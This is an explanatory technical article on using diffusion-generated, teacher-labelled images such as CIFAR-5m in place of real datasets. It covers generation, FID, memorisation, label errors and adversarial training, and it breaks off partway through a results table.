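# Diffusion-generated images with teacher-model labels as stand-ins for real datasets: what the accuracy gaps show

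## Why researchers replace real images with generated ones

A stand-in set is a collection of artificial, labelled images that researchers use in place of a real dataset, usually because the real one has too few images for their experiment. One neural network, a diffusion model, generates images that resemble the real ones, and another, a large image classifier, gives each a label such as "frog" or "truck". The best-known stand-in set, CIFAR-5m, has about six million images in the style of CIFAR-10, a much smaller real dataset. Nakkiran, Neyshabur and Sedghi (2020) released CIFAR-5m with their paper *The Deep Bootstrap Framework*. A network trained on these images makes more mistakes on real photographs than one trained on real photographs, but how much that matters depends on what the images are used for.

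### Classifiers, errors and generalisation

An image classifier takes the pixels of an image and outputs a probability for each class. For a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, the input is 3,072 numbers (a red, a green and a blue value for each pixel). For a task with ten classes, the output is ten probabilities that sum to one, and the most probable class is the prediction. Training adjusts the numbers inside the network, called its parameters. An optimiser takes a small batch of labelled images, computes how much probability the network gave to the correct labels, and shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that would raise that probability. Ordinary training goes through the full set of images many times, and each pass is called an epoch.

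Much of this research uses CIFAR-10. Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset* describes 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels, with 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. There are 6,000 images in each of ten classes: airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. The dataset is small but still widely used. *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, counts more than 15,000 papers with CIFAR-10 results.

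The training error is the share of training images that a classifier gets wrong, and it is a poor guide to performance on new images. Dive into Deep Learning's *Generalization* illustrates this with two students preparing for an exam. One memorises the answers to past papers, so she scores 100% on old questions but may struggle with new ones. The other has a worse memory but is good at spotting patterns, and scores about 90% on both. To distinguish memorising from learning patterns, researchers report a classifier's error on a test set that isn't used in training. A classifier generalises when its performance on the training images carries over to new ones.

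All of this assumes that training and test images are drawn independently from the same distribution, meaning the same source with the same frequencies of everything in it. *Dive into Deep Learning* states that without this assumption, or another about how the two sources are related, training on one source implies nothing about error on the other. Stand-in sets are a problem because they may not meet the same-distribution assumption.

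Modern networks add a complication of their own. The classical approach splits the test error into two parts and studies each separately:

test error = training error + (test error − training error)

A large network can fit its training set almost perfectly. Its training error is then near zero, and the gap between training and test error is almost the whole test error, so splitting test error into these two parts explains little. Nakkiran and colleagues instead proposed comparing a network trained on the same images in every epoch with an identical one trained for equally many steps on images that never repeat. If both reach similar test errors, reusing images does little harm, and a network's success on new images depends largely on how quickly it learns from images it hasn't seen before.

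### Five million different images

The difficulty is getting enough fresh images. A typical CIFAR-10 run makes 100 passes over 50,000 training images, or 5 million image presentations, which takes roughly 39,000 steps with 128 images in each batch. The companion run needs just as many presentations but with a different image every time, so it requires 5 million distinct labelled images. That is a hundred times the size of the CIFAR-10 training set, and any test images would be in addition.

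Real images in that quantity are hard to find. *How Much Data Are Augmentations Worth?* (2022) used CINIC-10, a larger real dataset with the same ten classes as CIFAR-10, to study training-set size. Removing CIFAR-10 images and exact duplicates left 192,000 images in its largest training subset, about one twenty-sixth of what the never-repeating run requires. CINIC-10's test images were also harder than CIFAR-10's, so even a real dataset with the same class names poses a somewhat different task.

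The obvious source of more images was 80 Million Tiny Images, the web collection from which CIFAR-10 was drawn, but its creators at MIT and New York University took it offline because it contained racist and otherwise offensive content, and asked researchers to delete their copies (VentureBeat, *MIT takes down 80 Million Tiny Images data set*). New photographs would need new labels, and people make mistakes when labelling because the work is tedious. *When Does Training on Synthetic Data Provably Work?* (Odunlami, Riedlinger and Gottschalk, 2026) lists this among the reasons for the interest in generated data.

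Another way to deal with a shortage of real images is to make the task easier. In one set of experiments with real photographs, Nakkiran and colleagues merged classes of ImageNet, a much larger image collection, into a two-way choice between hunting dogs and birds, which left them with 155,000 images. Their ordinary run made 120 passes over 10,000 of these. The companion run was meant to use only fresh images, but it had to go through the full 155,000 almost eight times, with random crops and flips to make the repeats less alike.

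### Where the pictures and the labels come from

A diffusion model is a network that can turn noise into pictures. *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (Ho, Jain and Abbeel, 2020) described the one used to generate CIFAR-5m. Training adds random noise to real images on a scale of 1,000 small steps, until nothing recognisable is left, and the network learns to predict the noise so that it can remove it. To make a new picture, the model starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time. Different starting noise gives a different picture, so the model can make any number of them, but they all draw on a finite set of real images. Everything it has learned about frogs, for example, comes from the 5,000 frogs in the CIFAR-10 training set.

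The generated images come without class labels, so a teacher model labels them. The teacher is a classifier that was first trained on a far larger image collection ("pre-trained") and then trained further on the target task. Each image's label is the class to which the teacher assigns the highest probability.

This is close to knowledge distillation, in which one network, the student, learns from another network's outputs instead of human-written labels. Even with an accurate teacher, the results depend heavily on which images the teacher labels. *Data-Free Learning of Student Networks* (2019) reports an example on CIFAR-10, with a teacher that was right on 95.58% of test images. A student that learned from the teacher's outputs on random noise reached 28.29%. Another student learned from photographs in CIFAR-100, which has 100 other classes but many similar images, and reached 90.65%, still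 about five points below the teacher.

*Synthetic Data from Diffusion Models* (2023) distinguishes ordinary distillation, which transfers knowledge through labels, from the use of a diffusion model, which transfers it through images. CIFAR-5m does both, so a network trained on it can inherit faults from both the generator and the teacher, and its error rate alone won't show which faults came from which source.

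The loss in accuracy also varies widely. *Is Synthetic Data From Diffusion Models Ready for Knowledge Distillation?* (2023) trained students on diffusion-generated images and tested them on real CIFAR-100 photographs. Across five teacher-student pairs, the student scored between 0.5 and 19.5 percentage points below its teacher. Students are usually smaller networks than their teachers, which probably explains part of the gap.

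### Three reasons to train on generated images

Many people who train classifiers on generated images want a better classifier. They may have few real examples of some class, or real images too sensitive to share. *Beyond Real Data* (2025) tested mixtures on CIFAR-10 ranging from one generated image for every two real ones to nine generated images for each real one. When the goal is a better classifier, generated images are good if they reduce its error on real images, even if they look odd.

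*Learning with Synthetic Data via SGD in High-Dimensional Linear Regression* (2026) includes a CIFAR-10 experiment that varied the share of generated images within a fixed training budget. Larger shares led to a higher final loss on real test images, and the difference remained with a bigger budget. Training in two stages instead of on a mixture kept the loss falling as the budget grew and gave slightly better results with large budgets.

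Other researchers want to evaluate the generator. They train the same classifier separately on each generator's output and compare the results. *Annealed Lévy Diffusion via Gaussian Surrogate Reverse Dynamics* (2026) compared three generators this way, all trained on a version of CIFAR-10 in which some classes had far fewer images than others. One teacher model labelled all the generated images, and each new classifier trained on a mix of generated and real images. The classifiers reached 91.72%, 91.61% and 91.42% accuracy on real test images.

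The paper's own method came first by only 0.11 points, or eleven images out of 10,000, with a single training run per generator, which is weak evidence for a ranking. The teacher, trained only on real data, scored 93.43%, so none of the three generators looks like a good way to train a better classifier. This is not a problem when the goal is to grade the generators, since that requires only a fair comparison between them.

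The third purpose, and the main one here, is to stand in for a real dataset in research. The researcher wants to learn about training itself and doesn't intend to use the trained model. Nikolaou, Scheunemann and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Reach*, used CIFAR-5m this way to study scaling laws, the regular relations between a model's loss and its size, data and computing budget. They trained models in a single pass to predict each image's next pixel.

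Researchers sometimes use generated images because they can draw more from the same source whenever they need them, which they can't do with real photographs. *Understanding Generalization in Diffusion Distillation via Probability Flow Distance* (2025) treats a diffusion model trained on CIFAR-10 as if it were the true source of images, and draws both the training and the test data for other diffusion models from it.

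One difference between using generated images as a stand-in for real ones and using them for the other two purposes is that low error is no longer the goal. If the generated images were easier to classify than real ones, the error rates would be lower but the set would be a worse substitute.

The relevant comparison is also between findings on generated and real images, rather than between a classifier's accuracy on each. Nakkiran and colleagues draw both training and test images from CIFAR-5m, so the same-distribution assumption holds within their experiments. It is riskier to conclude that networks behave the same way on photographs. A classifier trained on CIFAR-5m might do badly on real images even though the finding holds for them, or do well even though it doesn't.

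How closely results on generated images must match those on real images depends on the finding. A claim that one architecture beats another requires only that the two rank in the same order, while a claim about the exponent of a scaling law requires the whole curve to have the same shape. Nikolaou and colleagues study next-pixel prediction, which uses no class labels, so the teacher's mistakes cannot affect their results, but the generator's can.

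Researchers generate images when they don't have enough suitable real ones with labels, so they can't directly compare training on 5 million generated images with training on 5 million real ones. *How Feature Learning Can Improve Neural Scaling Laws* (2024) cites a 2023 result that networks follow very similar trajectories on CIFAR-5m and CIFAR-10 as long as no image repeats. This is reassuring, but CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images, so the comparison without repeats covers only the first hundredth of a run on 5 million images.

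In the same paper, networks trained on CIFAR-5m improved at first at about the rate the theory predicted, then faster after enough training. The paper attributes the faster improvement to effects in nonlinear networks that its theory leaves out. That may well be right, but it could also be a quirk of the generated images, and the CIFAR-5m experiment alone can't separate the two explanations.

### CIFAR-5m and the question it raises

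Nakkiran and colleagues built CIFAR-5m by generating images with the published diffusion model of Ho and colleagues and labelling them with a teacher model that is 98.5% accurate on CIFAR-10. They used 5 million of the images for training and kept the rest for testing. Sedghi and Nakkiran (2021) explain in *A New Lens on Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* that the set was made this large so that it would be "virtually infinite" for a network training on it. Other researchers have since used it in unrelated work. *ModHiFi* (2025), a study of pruning (cutting parts out of a trained network while preserving its accuracy), used 10,000 CIFAR-5m images per class in its CIFAR-10 experiments. The dataset's page, *CIFAR-5m*, describes its distribution as "close for research purposes" to that of CIFAR-10. It also reports that a ResNet18, a standard classifier, has an error rate of 11.0%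 on real test images after training on the generated images, compared with 5.0% after training on real ones.

Even when generated images closely resemble real ones, a finding based on them may not hold for real images. Odunlami and colleagues prove that a sufficiently flexible classifier can be nearly perfect on generated data and nearly always wrong on real data that the generator fails to cover, even when the two distributions are arbitrarily close by a standard measure of distance. They also built such a classifier, using 32,200 generated counterparts of ImageNet photographs. Its error was as low as 0.5% on the generated images but 99.25% on the real ones.

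That classifier was designed to fail, however. Among the normally trained networks in the same study, those with lower error on generated images also tended to have lower error on real ones. According to the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, accuracy figures do not carry over even between similar real datasets, but model rankings do to a surprising degree. The rankings from ImageNet held on ImageNot, a set of noisy web images designed to differ from ImageNet as much as possible in everything except size. The ranking of architectures on CIFAR-5m is therefore more likely to carry over to real photographs than their error rates are.

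## Generating the images

The generator behind CIFAR-5m learns to remove the noise that Ho and colleagues add to real images over T = 1,000 steps. They first rescale every pixel value from 0–255 to the range −1 to 1, and x₀ is the resulting list of 3,072 numbers.

### Adding noise and removing it

Step t of the noising process is

xₜ = √(1 − βₜ) · xₜ₋₁ + √βₜ · ε

Here xₜ is the image after t steps, ε is a new list of 3,072 random numbers from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and βₜ sets how much noise the step adds. βₜ rises linearly from 0.0001 at the first step to 0.02 at the last. The factor √(1 − βₜ) shrinks the old image slightly so that the pixel values don't keep spreading out as noise accumulates.

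Adding normal noise many times has the same effect as adding a larger amount once, so there is a formula for jumping straight to any step:

xₜ = √ᾱₜ · x₀ + √(1 − ᾱₜ) · ε

In this formula, αₜ = 1 − βₜ, and ᾱₜ is the product of α₁ through αₜ. The weight on the original image, √ᾱₜ, falls to about 0.28 halfway through and 0.006 at the end, when the image is almost entirely noise.

The denoising network has 35.7 million parameters. For each training example, the program picks a real image, a random step t and random noise ε, and mixes them with the formula above. The network receives xₜ and t and has to predict ε. Its loss is

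L = average of ‖ε − ε̂(xₜ, t)‖²

where ε̂(xₜ, t) is the network's prediction and ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared differences over all 3,072 numbers. Probability theory would give each step t its own weight in this average. Ho and colleagues dropped the weights, which puts less emphasis on nearly clean images and more on very noisy ones. The resulting model described the data slightly less well by the standard statistical measure, but its images were much better.

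To generate an image, the program starts with pure noise as x₁₀₀₀ and repeats the following update from t = 1,000 down to t = 1:

xₜ₋₁ = (1/√αₜ) · [xₜ − (βₜ/√(1 − ᾱₜ)) · ε̂(xₜ, t)] + σₜ · z

The bracket subtracts a small part of the noise the network predicts, and dividing by √αₜ undoes the shrinking. The last term adds a little new noise, where z is another list of normal random numbers and σₜ sets its size. One choice that worked well is σₜ² = βₜ. The added noise makes each step a random draw from the plausible, slightly cleaner images instead of a single best guess. The final step omits this term. Large shapes appear early in the run and fine details at the end.

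### The CIFAR-5m recipe and its cost

Nakkiran and colleagues used Ho and colleagues' public sampling code and trained model, which had learned from the CIFAR-10 training images and none of the test images. Generation was unconditional, meaning the network received a noisy image and a step number but no class name, so chance determined whether a run produced a frog or a truck.

Each sampling step requires one evaluation of the network. The description of CIFAR-5m gives no step count, but Ho and colleagues used 1,000 steps in all their experiments. At 1,000 steps per image, six million images would take six billion evaluations. Ho and colleagues report that generating a batch of 256 images takes 17 seconds on a TPU v3-8, a Google accelerator they compare to eight V100 graphics cards. At that speed, the whole set would take about 111 hours, about ten times the 10.6 hours they needed to train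 the generator. The work is easy to split between machines because no image depends on another.

### Fréchet Inception Distance

Most comparisons of generators use the Fréchet Inception Distance, or FID, which Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues (2017), in *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule*, introduced. It compares two sets of images through Inception, a classifier trained on ImageNet. Inception turns each image into a list of features, which respond to things like textures and shapes. FID then summarises each set by the average of its features, m, and by their covariance matrix C, which records how much the features vary and which ones vary together:

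FID = ‖m₁ − m₂‖² + Tr(C₁ + C₂ − 2(C₁C₂)^½)

The subscripts stand for the two sets, and Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The FID is zero if both sets have the same averages and covariances. Heusel and colleagues checked that the FID rises steadily as images get worse, for instance when they blurred faces, covered parts of them with black rectangles or mixed ImageNet pictures into the set.

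Ho and colleagues report an FID of 3.17 between 50,000 generated images and the CIFAR-10 training set, and 5.24 between the generated images and the test set. Some of that difference probably comes from the test set's size, since FID tends to be higher when one of the sets is small.

FID combines fidelity (how realistic the images are) and variety in one number, so you can't tell from a poor score alone which is lacking. It also compares only the averages and covariances of the features. *Generative Data Augmentation Without External Data* (2026) points out that FID does not estimate total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. This matters for stand-in sets because a small total variation distance between real and generated labelled images would guarantee similar error rates on both, but a small FID does not.

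### Steps, classes, guidance and newer generators

Anyone making a stand-in set today could generate the images with far less computation. *Unified Directly Denoising for Both Variance Preserving and Variance Exploding Diffusion Models* (2024) collects published results for unconditional CIFAR-10 images. Some of these appear below, with the computation needed for six million images added. DDPM is the method of Ho and colleagues. DDIM and UniPC are samplers designed to take fewer, larger steps, and EDM is a later diffusion model.

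| Method | Network evaluations per image | FID | Evaluations for six million images |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDPM | 1,000 | 3.17 | 6 billion |
| DDIM | 10 | 13.36 | 60 million |
| UniPC | 10 | 3.87 | 60 million |
| EDM | 35 | 2.04 | 210 million |

For a given model, more sampling steps usually improve the images, but the gains shrink as steps are added. *Improving Denoising Diffusion Models via Simultaneous Estimation of Image and Noise* (2023) reports a CIFAR-10 model whose FID improved from 9.50 at 10 steps to 4.57 at 50, but only to 3.70 at 1,000. Results are much worse with very few steps. In *ModHiFi*, a diffusion model had an FID of 85.80 with four steps, 35.58 with five and 14.42 with six. Using too few steps mostly reduces fidelity, because each update has to remove more noise than the network can accurately estimate at once.

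Newer generators can also require a lot of computation. *Jumping up and down* (2026) describes a model that treats pixel values as whole numbers and reaches an FID of 2.07 with 2,048 steps, or 2.29 with 512. The amount of training matters as well as the method. *Generative Data Augmentation Without External Data* compares several generators trained on CIFAR-10 with a fixed budget. Its three diffusion-type models, including DDPM, had FIDs of up to 11.0, while a variational autoencoder, an older kind of generator, had an FID of 113.9. A later section covers whether a lower FID also leads to more accurate classifiers.

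A class-conditional generator takes the class as an extra input, which lets the researcher set the number of images per class and often improves fidelity a little. For StyleGAN2, which is not a diffusion model, Ho and colleagues list scores of 2.67 with the class input and 3.26 without it (lower is better). Generating a thousand frog images ensures that the set contains frogs, but not that they are as varied as real ones.

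A class-conditional model also allows guidance, which exaggerates the effect of the class name. In the most common form, the program makes two noise predictions at every step, one with the class c and one without, and uses

ε̂(xₜ, t, c) + w · [ε̂(xₜ, t, c) − ε̂(xₜ, t)]

The number w is the guidance strength, and w = 0 turns guidance off. A higher w makes images easier to recognise as members of their class, but less varied. Marion and Wu (2026), in *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization*, note that guidance improves how images look but worsens the model's likelihood, a measure of how well it describes the data. Guidance is probably a poor choice for a stand-in set, because real datasets contain photographs that are hard to classify and a good substitute needs such images too. CIFAR-5m avoids this problem because its generator had no class input for guidance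 to exaggerate.

### An unexplained score for CIFAR-5m

*ModHiFi* also reports an FID of 15.95 between the CIFAR-10 training set and a random sample of CIFAR-5m with 10,000 images from each class. This is about five times the generator's published score, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.

The sample size can't explain the score, because 100,000 images, twice as many as Ho and colleagues used, should if anything lower it. Equal class sizes are also an unlikely cause, because CIFAR-10 has equal classes too. Sampling with fewer steps could produce a score in this range, as the DDIM result at 10 steps shows, but nothing in Nakkiran and colleagues' description suggests that they did this.

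Image processing is a more plausible explanation. *Wuerstchen* (2023) found that saving real photographs as JPEGs at 70% quality was enough to give them an FID of 10.469. *On Aliased Resizing and Surprising Subtleties in GAN Evaluation* (2021) found that compression worsens the score more when images are small, and that the resizing method also affects it. CIFAR-10 images are 32 by 32 pixels, much smaller than the images Inception was built for, so FID measurements on them normally involve resizing.

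*ModHiFi* gives an FID of only 4.74 for another sample of 100,000 diffusion-generated images, this time compared with CIFAR-100, which is evidence against a general measurement error. If the same software produced both numbers, a fault in it should have raised both, so the problem would more likely lie in the CIFAR-5m files or in how the software read them. This is a guess, but running Ho and colleagues' own FID code on 50,000 random CIFAR-5m images would narrow down the cause. The FID of 3.17 is the published generator's score and may not describe the images that researchers download.

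### In what sense the images are fresh

The trained generator makes each CIFAR-5m image from its own random noise, so the images are independent draws from a single distribution, regardless of their quality. This is true of both the training and test sets. Experiments that need a new image at every step can therefore get one from CIFAR-5m.

However, all six million generated images depend on the same 50,000 CIFAR-10 photographs, so they are not independent draws from the source of CIFAR-10. If CIFAR-10 contains too few red trucks, the generator will tend to make too few as well. Generating another million images won't correct this, because more images only give a more exact picture of the generator's distribution and add no information about the real one.

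*The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) tested how much the generated images depend on the particular training photographs by training two diffusion models on separate sets of 2,048 celebrity faces, with no face in common. The two models' images became more similar at first, then diverged with further training as each model moved towards its own training set. Until they began to diverge, then, the models mostly reflected what the two sets shared rather than what was particular to either. However, some of the agreement may come from the models having the same architecture, and two models that agree can both be wrong.

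The worst case for a stand-in set, past the turning point, is a generator that only reproduces its training images. Such a generator would turn CIFAR-5m into the same 50,000 pictures repeated about 120 times. Comparing training on repeated images with training on fresh ones would then be pointless, since both runs would use repeated images.

### Copies of training images

Diffusion models would copy if training worked perfectly. Gu, Du and colleagues (2023), in *On Memorization in Diffusion Models*, work out what the ideal network does when it minimises the loss on a finite training set. Its estimate of the clean image is a weighted average of the training images, in which training image xᵢ has a weight proportional to

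exp(−‖xₜ − √ᾱₜ · xᵢ‖² / 2(1 − ᾱₜ))

As the noise shrinks, the closest training image gets nearly all the weight, and sampling ends with a copy of it. Real networks generate new images only because they don't exactly match the ideal denoiser.

FID does not reveal whether a model is copying its training images. Marion and Wu trained models on parts of CIFAR-10 and tracked them as they shifted from generating new images to reproducing training images. The FID was almost the same whether they measured it against the training images or against unseen test images. Gu and colleagues also report that models that copy a large share of their training data have close to the best FIDs. To detect copies, researchers therefore have to compare generated images with training images directly.

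In the best-known search for copies, *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (2023) trained 16 unconditional models, each on a random half of the CIFAR-10 training set, and generated about a million images. Pixel distance alone was useless for finding copies, because any plain blue sky is close to any other. Instead, an image was counted as a copy if it was unusually close to one training image compared with the 50 nearest ones. The search found copies of 1,280 different training images, or 2.5% of the set. That is about 0.12% of the generated images, though the real share could be higher because repeated copies of the same photograph counted once. *Quantifying the Ease of Reproducing Training Data in Unconditional Diffusion Models* (2025) found that nearly the same photographs were copied whichever model made the images, so the cause seems to lie in the photographs.

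Other searches found no copies of training images. Gu and colleagues trained EDM on all 50,000 images and saw no copies among 10,000 samples at any point in training. *Training Denoising Models of Any Architecture Without Stored Images* (2026) got the same result with several newer models. Images generated by models with standard training were typically 0.168 away from their nearest training image, no closer than training images were to their own nearest neighbors in the set (0.166). The same check flagged 19 of 10,000 real test images as near-duplicates of training images.

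A rate of 0.12% would mean about twelve copies in 10,000 samples, so luck doesn't explain why these searches found none. One difference is that the 16 models had only half as many training images, and another is how copies were identified. Gu and colleagues and the 2026 study count an image as a copy only if its nearest training image is less than a third as far away as the second nearest. CIFAR-10 contains many duplicate photographs, and a perfect copy of one of those has two equally near neighbours, so the test counts it as new. Models also copy duplicated images most readily. *Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics* (2023) found exact copies when examining 13 generators on CIFAR-10, but gave no total because similar training images made its test unreliable.

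None of these searches covered CIFAR-5m. If its generator copied at a rate of 0.12%, about 7,000 of the set's six million images would be copies, which is too few to undermine the set's use as a source of fresh images.

### When copying begins

Research from 2025 and 2026 gives some reason to think that the generator stopped training well before copying became common. In *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025) trained diffusion models on between 128 and 32,768 small greyscale faces. Good images appeared after about 100,000 training steps, regardless of set size. Copying began later, after roughly 300 steps per training image, so doubling the number of images doubled the number of steps before copying began. Larger sets still delayed copying when every step used the whole training set, so the delay wasn't simply due to each image being used less often.

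Ho and colleagues trained for 800,000 steps on 50,000 images, which is 16 steps per image. Their network was about nine times as large as the one that gave the figure of 300, and Bonnaire and colleagues found that wider networks start copying sooner. Ho and colleagues also used colour images and a different optimiser, so the comparison is rough, but 16 is far below 300.

Experiments on CIFAR-10 found that diffusion models copy their training images less when the training set is larger. With their usual training, Gu and colleagues found almost no copying for sets of 10,000 or 20,000 images, but noticeable copying at 5,000. With 1,000 images and ten times as much training, over 90% of the output was copies. Marion and Wu also found that copying starts later with larger training sets, and sooner with larger models. They consider it mostly settled that large-scale models don't copy because their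 training ends before copying starts. *Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models* (2026) also found that a larger network needs more training images to avoid copying. *On the Edge of Memorization in Diffusion Models* (Buchanan, Pai and colleagues, 2025) could predict, in simplified settings, the model size at which copying takes over.

A diffusion model can copy its training images even when the training set is large. Gu and colleagues gave each of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 images a random, meaningless label and trained a class-conditional model on them. More than 65% of its output was copies, compared with none for the ordinary model. Real class names don't seem to cause copying, as the 2026 study found no copies from class-conditional CIFAR-10 models.

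Models can also copy parts of images without copying a whole image, and all of these searches would miss that. *Diffusion Models Preferentially Memorize Prototypical Examples* (Aparicio Rodriguez, Borovykh and colleagues, 2026) studied this with artificial strings built from known rules, which made it possible to count every reused piece. The models copied strings made of common pieces first, even when the training set had no duplicates. They produced the common pieces too often even before they copied whole strings, and the study found the same pattern in image models. A generator that passes every test for copied photographs may therefore still make too many typical images, which is one possible cause of the accuracy gap.

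## Labelling the images with a teacher model

Nakkiran and colleagues used BiT-M-R152x2 as the teacher for CIFAR-5m. It is one of the Big Transfer models that Google released for reuse on smaller tasks. R152x2 means a 152-layer ResNet with layers twice the usual width, and M means the model was first trained on ImageNet-21k, a collection of about 14 million labelled images. Nakkiran and colleagues then fine-tuned it (trained it further) on CIFAR-10 to reach its 98.5% accuracy.

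Nakkiran and colleagues don't say outright that each label is the teacher's most probable class, but that is the usual rule.

### What 98.5% means for generated images

If the teacher were as accurate on generated images as on photographs, about 90,000 of the six million labels would be wrong. The real number is probably higher, because the teacher never trained on generated images and some of them have no clear class. A generated image that looks half like a cat and half like a dog may have no correct label to compare with the teacher's because, unlike a blurry photograph, it doesn't show a real animal that the photographer could identify.

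One way to check a teacher without correct labels is to compare it with other teachers. Sehwag, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2021) did this in *Robust Learning Meets Generative Models*, using images from the same kind of diffusion model, including the six million that Nakkiran and colleagues had released. They compared BiT, which was 98.5% accurate on CIFAR-10, with SplitNet (98.7%) and LaNet (99.0%). The three classifiers gave different labels to up to 10% of the generated images.

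That is far more disagreement than is possible on the real test set. Two classifiers can only disagree on an image if at least one of them is wrong, so BiT and LaNet can disagree on at most 1.5% + 1.0% = 2.5% of the real test images. If two teachers disagree on 10% of the generated images, and each image has one correct label, their error rates must add up to at least 10%. At least one of them is then wrong on 5% or more, which is over three times BiT's error rate on the real test images.

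Sehwag and colleagues looked at some of the disputed images and found some that weren't photorealistic, some with wrong labels, and some that a person would also struggle to classify, but they don't say how many of each. The share of wrong labels could also be higher than the 10% figure, because all three classifiers learned from the same CIFAR-10 photographs and may make some of the same mistakes, which comparing them can't reveal.

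People could settle much of this by labelling a random sample, with "none of these" as an option. A thousand images would be enough to measure an error rate of around 5% to within about 1.4 percentage points.

A teacher's mistakes are also likely to follow patterns. Suppose it labels most deer in snow as horses. A student network can learn that rule, and it will then make the same mistake on real photographs. But on CIFAR-5m's own test images, the mistake counts as correct because the teacher labelled those too, so testing on them measures agreement with the teacher.

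### Why the Bayes error is zero

The Bayes error is the lowest error rate that any classifier could reach on a distribution. It is above zero when the same image can come with different labels, because no classifier can then be right every time. If p(c | x) is the probability that image x has label c, then

Bayes error = average over images of [1 − max p(c | x)]

where the maximum is over the ten classes.

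If the label is always the teacher's top class, it is a fixed function of the image. One class has p(c | x) = 1 and the others have 0, so the Bayes error is zero, however ambiguous the images are. Suppose the teacher gives one class a probability of 1 for 90% of the images, and gives "cat" 0.6 and "dog" 0.4 for the other 10%. Drawing each label at random from these probabilities would give a Bayes error of 0.1 × 0.4 = 4%, whereas always choosing the top class gives 0%.

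The teacher makes no errors on CIFAR-5m's test images, because its own predictions are the labels. A ResNet18 gets roughly one in ten of them wrong, but all of these errors are avoidable in principle.

The teacher's labels can be hard to learn even though their Bayes error is zero. Two nearly identical images can fall on opposite sides of the teacher's boundary between cats and dogs, one at 51% cat and the other at 49%. The exact position of that boundary depends on randomness in the teacher's training. A student with 5,000 examples per class is unlikely to learn it, so the labels of such images are almost as unpredictable for the student as coin flips. Nobody has counted the images this close to a boundary, but the disagreement between teachers suggests that they could make up several percent of the total.

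Random crops and flips during training also add a little label noise, because the altered image keeps the original's label even though the teacher might have classified it differently.

The zero Bayes error also affects how to interpret Nakkiran and colleagues' choice to report mostly soft-error, which is one minus the probability that a network gives to the correct label. They chose it partly because of distributions with a Bayes error above zero. For example, some images might be labelled "cat" 60% of the time and "dog" 40% of the time. A network trained on unlimited fresh images learns to answer "cat" every time and is wrong on 40% of them. A network that fits a finite training set exactly also fits its random labels, so its answers resemble random draws from the two classes, and it is wrong on 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 48% of images.

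The two error rates would differ even with enormous training sets. The soft-error is 48% for both networks, since the one with unlimited images outputs probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. CIFAR-5m uses the teacher's top class as the label, which leaves no randomness to fit, so this argument for soft-error doesn't apply to it with unlimited data. The argument may still matter in practice, because labels near the teacher's boundaries are effectively random for a network with a limited training set.

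In class-conditional generation, the label is instead the class name that the researcher gave the generator. The generator could produce the same ambiguous picture for both "cat" and "dog", so the Bayes error can be above zero, as it can in a real dataset.

### Hard, sampled and soft labels

A hard label is the teacher's top class. A sampled label is a class drawn at random according to the teacher's probabilities, so an image at 60% cat has a 40% chance of another label. A soft label keeps all ten probabilities, and the student learns to reproduce them by minimising

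L = −Σ q(c) · log p(c)

where q(c) is the teacher's probability for class c, p(c) is the student's, and the sum runs over the ten classes. With a hard or sampled label, the loss is just −log p for the chosen class. Averaging that loss over many sampled labels for the same image gives exactly the soft-label formula. Soft labels therefore teach the same thing as sampled labels, on average, without the noise of the draw.

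Hard labels remove ambiguity that a real dataset might contain. Sampled labels restore some of it, but the amount is right only if the teacher's probabilities are realistic, and they may well not be. Nakkiran and colleagues note that training on reused images until convergence pushes a network's probabilities towards 0 and 1. A teacher trained many times on the same small dataset could be overconfident in this way, and its sampled labels would then be nearly the same as its hard ones.

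Soft labels give the student more information per image than a real dataset does. A CIFAR-10 photograph is labelled only "cat", whereas a soft label might also assign some probability to "dog" and almost none to "ship". This extra information helps train a better classifier, but it is a drawback in a stand-in dataset because a network might need fewer images to reach a given accuracy than it would with real labels. Sehwag and colleagues trained with hard labels, so their results don't show how large this effect would be.

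Hard labels look like the best default for replacing CIFAR-10 because they have the same form as the real labels. The teacher's probabilities would still be worth storing, since other researchers could use them to produce any of the three kinds of label. For six million images, they take up about 240 megabytes, compared with 18 gigabytes for the uncompressed pixels.

### Teacher labels in adversarial training

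Much of the early evidence on teacher labels comes from adversarial training, which aims to make classifiers resistant to attack. An attacker changes each colour value in an image slightly, typically by at most 8 on the scale from 0 to 255, to make the classifier mislabel it. Adversarial training searches for the most damaging change to each training image and trains the network to give the original label to the changed image. Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly under attack.

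Adversarial training needs much more data than ordinary training. In *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness*, Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues (2021) added a million images from Ho and colleagues' diffusion model to the CIFAR-10 training set, which raised a WideResNet's robust accuracy from 54.44% to 60.73%. Sehwag and colleagues independently found a similar gain, from 53.1% to 60.6%, using a slightly larger network and ten million images labelled by LaNet.

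Extra photographs helped even more. The WideResNet in Rebuffi and colleagues' study reached 63.05% with 500,000 images from 80 Million Tiny Images. A classifier labelled those photographs too, so the remaining difference of 2.3 points probably comes more from the images than from the use of a teacher.

Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues (2021) asked why generated images help at all in *Improving Robustness using Generated Data*, an expanded version of part of the same work. They identified conditions under which a network trained on generated images would be as robust as one trained on the true distribution. For a network of limited size, two conditions are enough together:

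- The teacher is right about every realistic image.
- The generator's distribution matches the real one.

When both conditions hold, training on generated images is the same problem as training on real ones, so the proof is short. If the network has unlimited size, the generated images can follow a different distribution from the real ones, as long as the generator has some chance of producing every kind of realistic image. The generator must also never produce a slightly altered realistic image that the teacher labels differently from the original. Otherwise, the network would have to give different labels to nearly identical images.

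No real teacher or generator meets these conditions, so Gowal and colleagues tested the effect of violating them. In one experiment, they replaced the usual teacher with a much weaker one. The table gives robust accuracy on real test images for WideResNets with 36 million and 267 million parameters.

| Training data | 36 million parameters | 267 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Real images only | 54.44% | 57.14% |
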